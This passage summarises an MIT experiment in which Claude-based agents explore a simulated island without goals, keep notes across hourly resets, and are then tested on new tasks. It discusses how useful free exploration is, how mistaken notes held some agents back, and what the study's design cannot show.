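An MIT experiment gives the most detailed picture of what such an agent does with free time and whether that time is useful. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had 30 hours. Every hour the island reset and the agent forgot the session, keeping only the notes it had written. The agents had no goals, and they built temples and invented games.

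The agents received no task, but they did receive a description of themselves, which told them that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved learning new things. So these 13 runs can't show how much of the exploring came from the model and how much from the instructions. (Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the description as a check.)

One agent discovered that throwing the rock hard produced extra cubes, and used them to spell its name. It then tried basketball and bowling, and spent about the last 15 hours laying out patterns and constellations, a different one each hour. Another agent drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It began each session by reading its list of what it had already made, then chose something that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. By its own rule, it found something new every hour and could have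 continued for a very long time. But it never climbed onto a raised platform, because it never worked out how to combine jumping with moving.

Some agents also rested, answering each automatic request to continue with a single dot. That could be a sign of satiation, but the agents later returned to their activities. Cloos and colleagues counted how many kinds of activity each agent had tried over the hours. But they used a fixed list of kinds, so the count would have to level off even if the agents never stopped inventing things.

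Each agent then had an hour for each of four tasks it had never been told about. Cloos and colleagues compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents without notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
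| Throw a block on to the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The notes account for the difference, since the model didn't change. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other tasks stayed the same. Six agents had discovered that a block goes much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

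So exploring without a goal produced useful knowledge, at least about this island. All four tasks took place there, so the results don't show that the agents would do better anywhere else. The comparison was also between 30 hours of exploration and none, and much of the benefit may have come early. The agent that spent its second 15 hours on patterns and constellations had already found the rock trick by its third hour.

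The island was also a safe place to explore. One agent threw the ring into the sea and got it back at the start of the next hour, so the ergodicity assumption that Cohen, Catt and Hutter dropped was nearly true there. Cloos and colleagues warn against letting agents improvise while they drive cars or work in factories, and recommend giving them purpose-built playgrounds.

Exploring left some agents worse off. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than the worst result from the agents without experience. One of the weakest builders had written in its notes that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and when the researchers deleted the note, the agent built taller towers. By rejecting the better method, the agent had stopped collecting the evidence that would have changed its mind. The agent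 that discovered the rock trick had made a similar mistake, recording as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed on anything. But it tried again from higher up, succeeded in placing the rock, and used it to climb the Spire.
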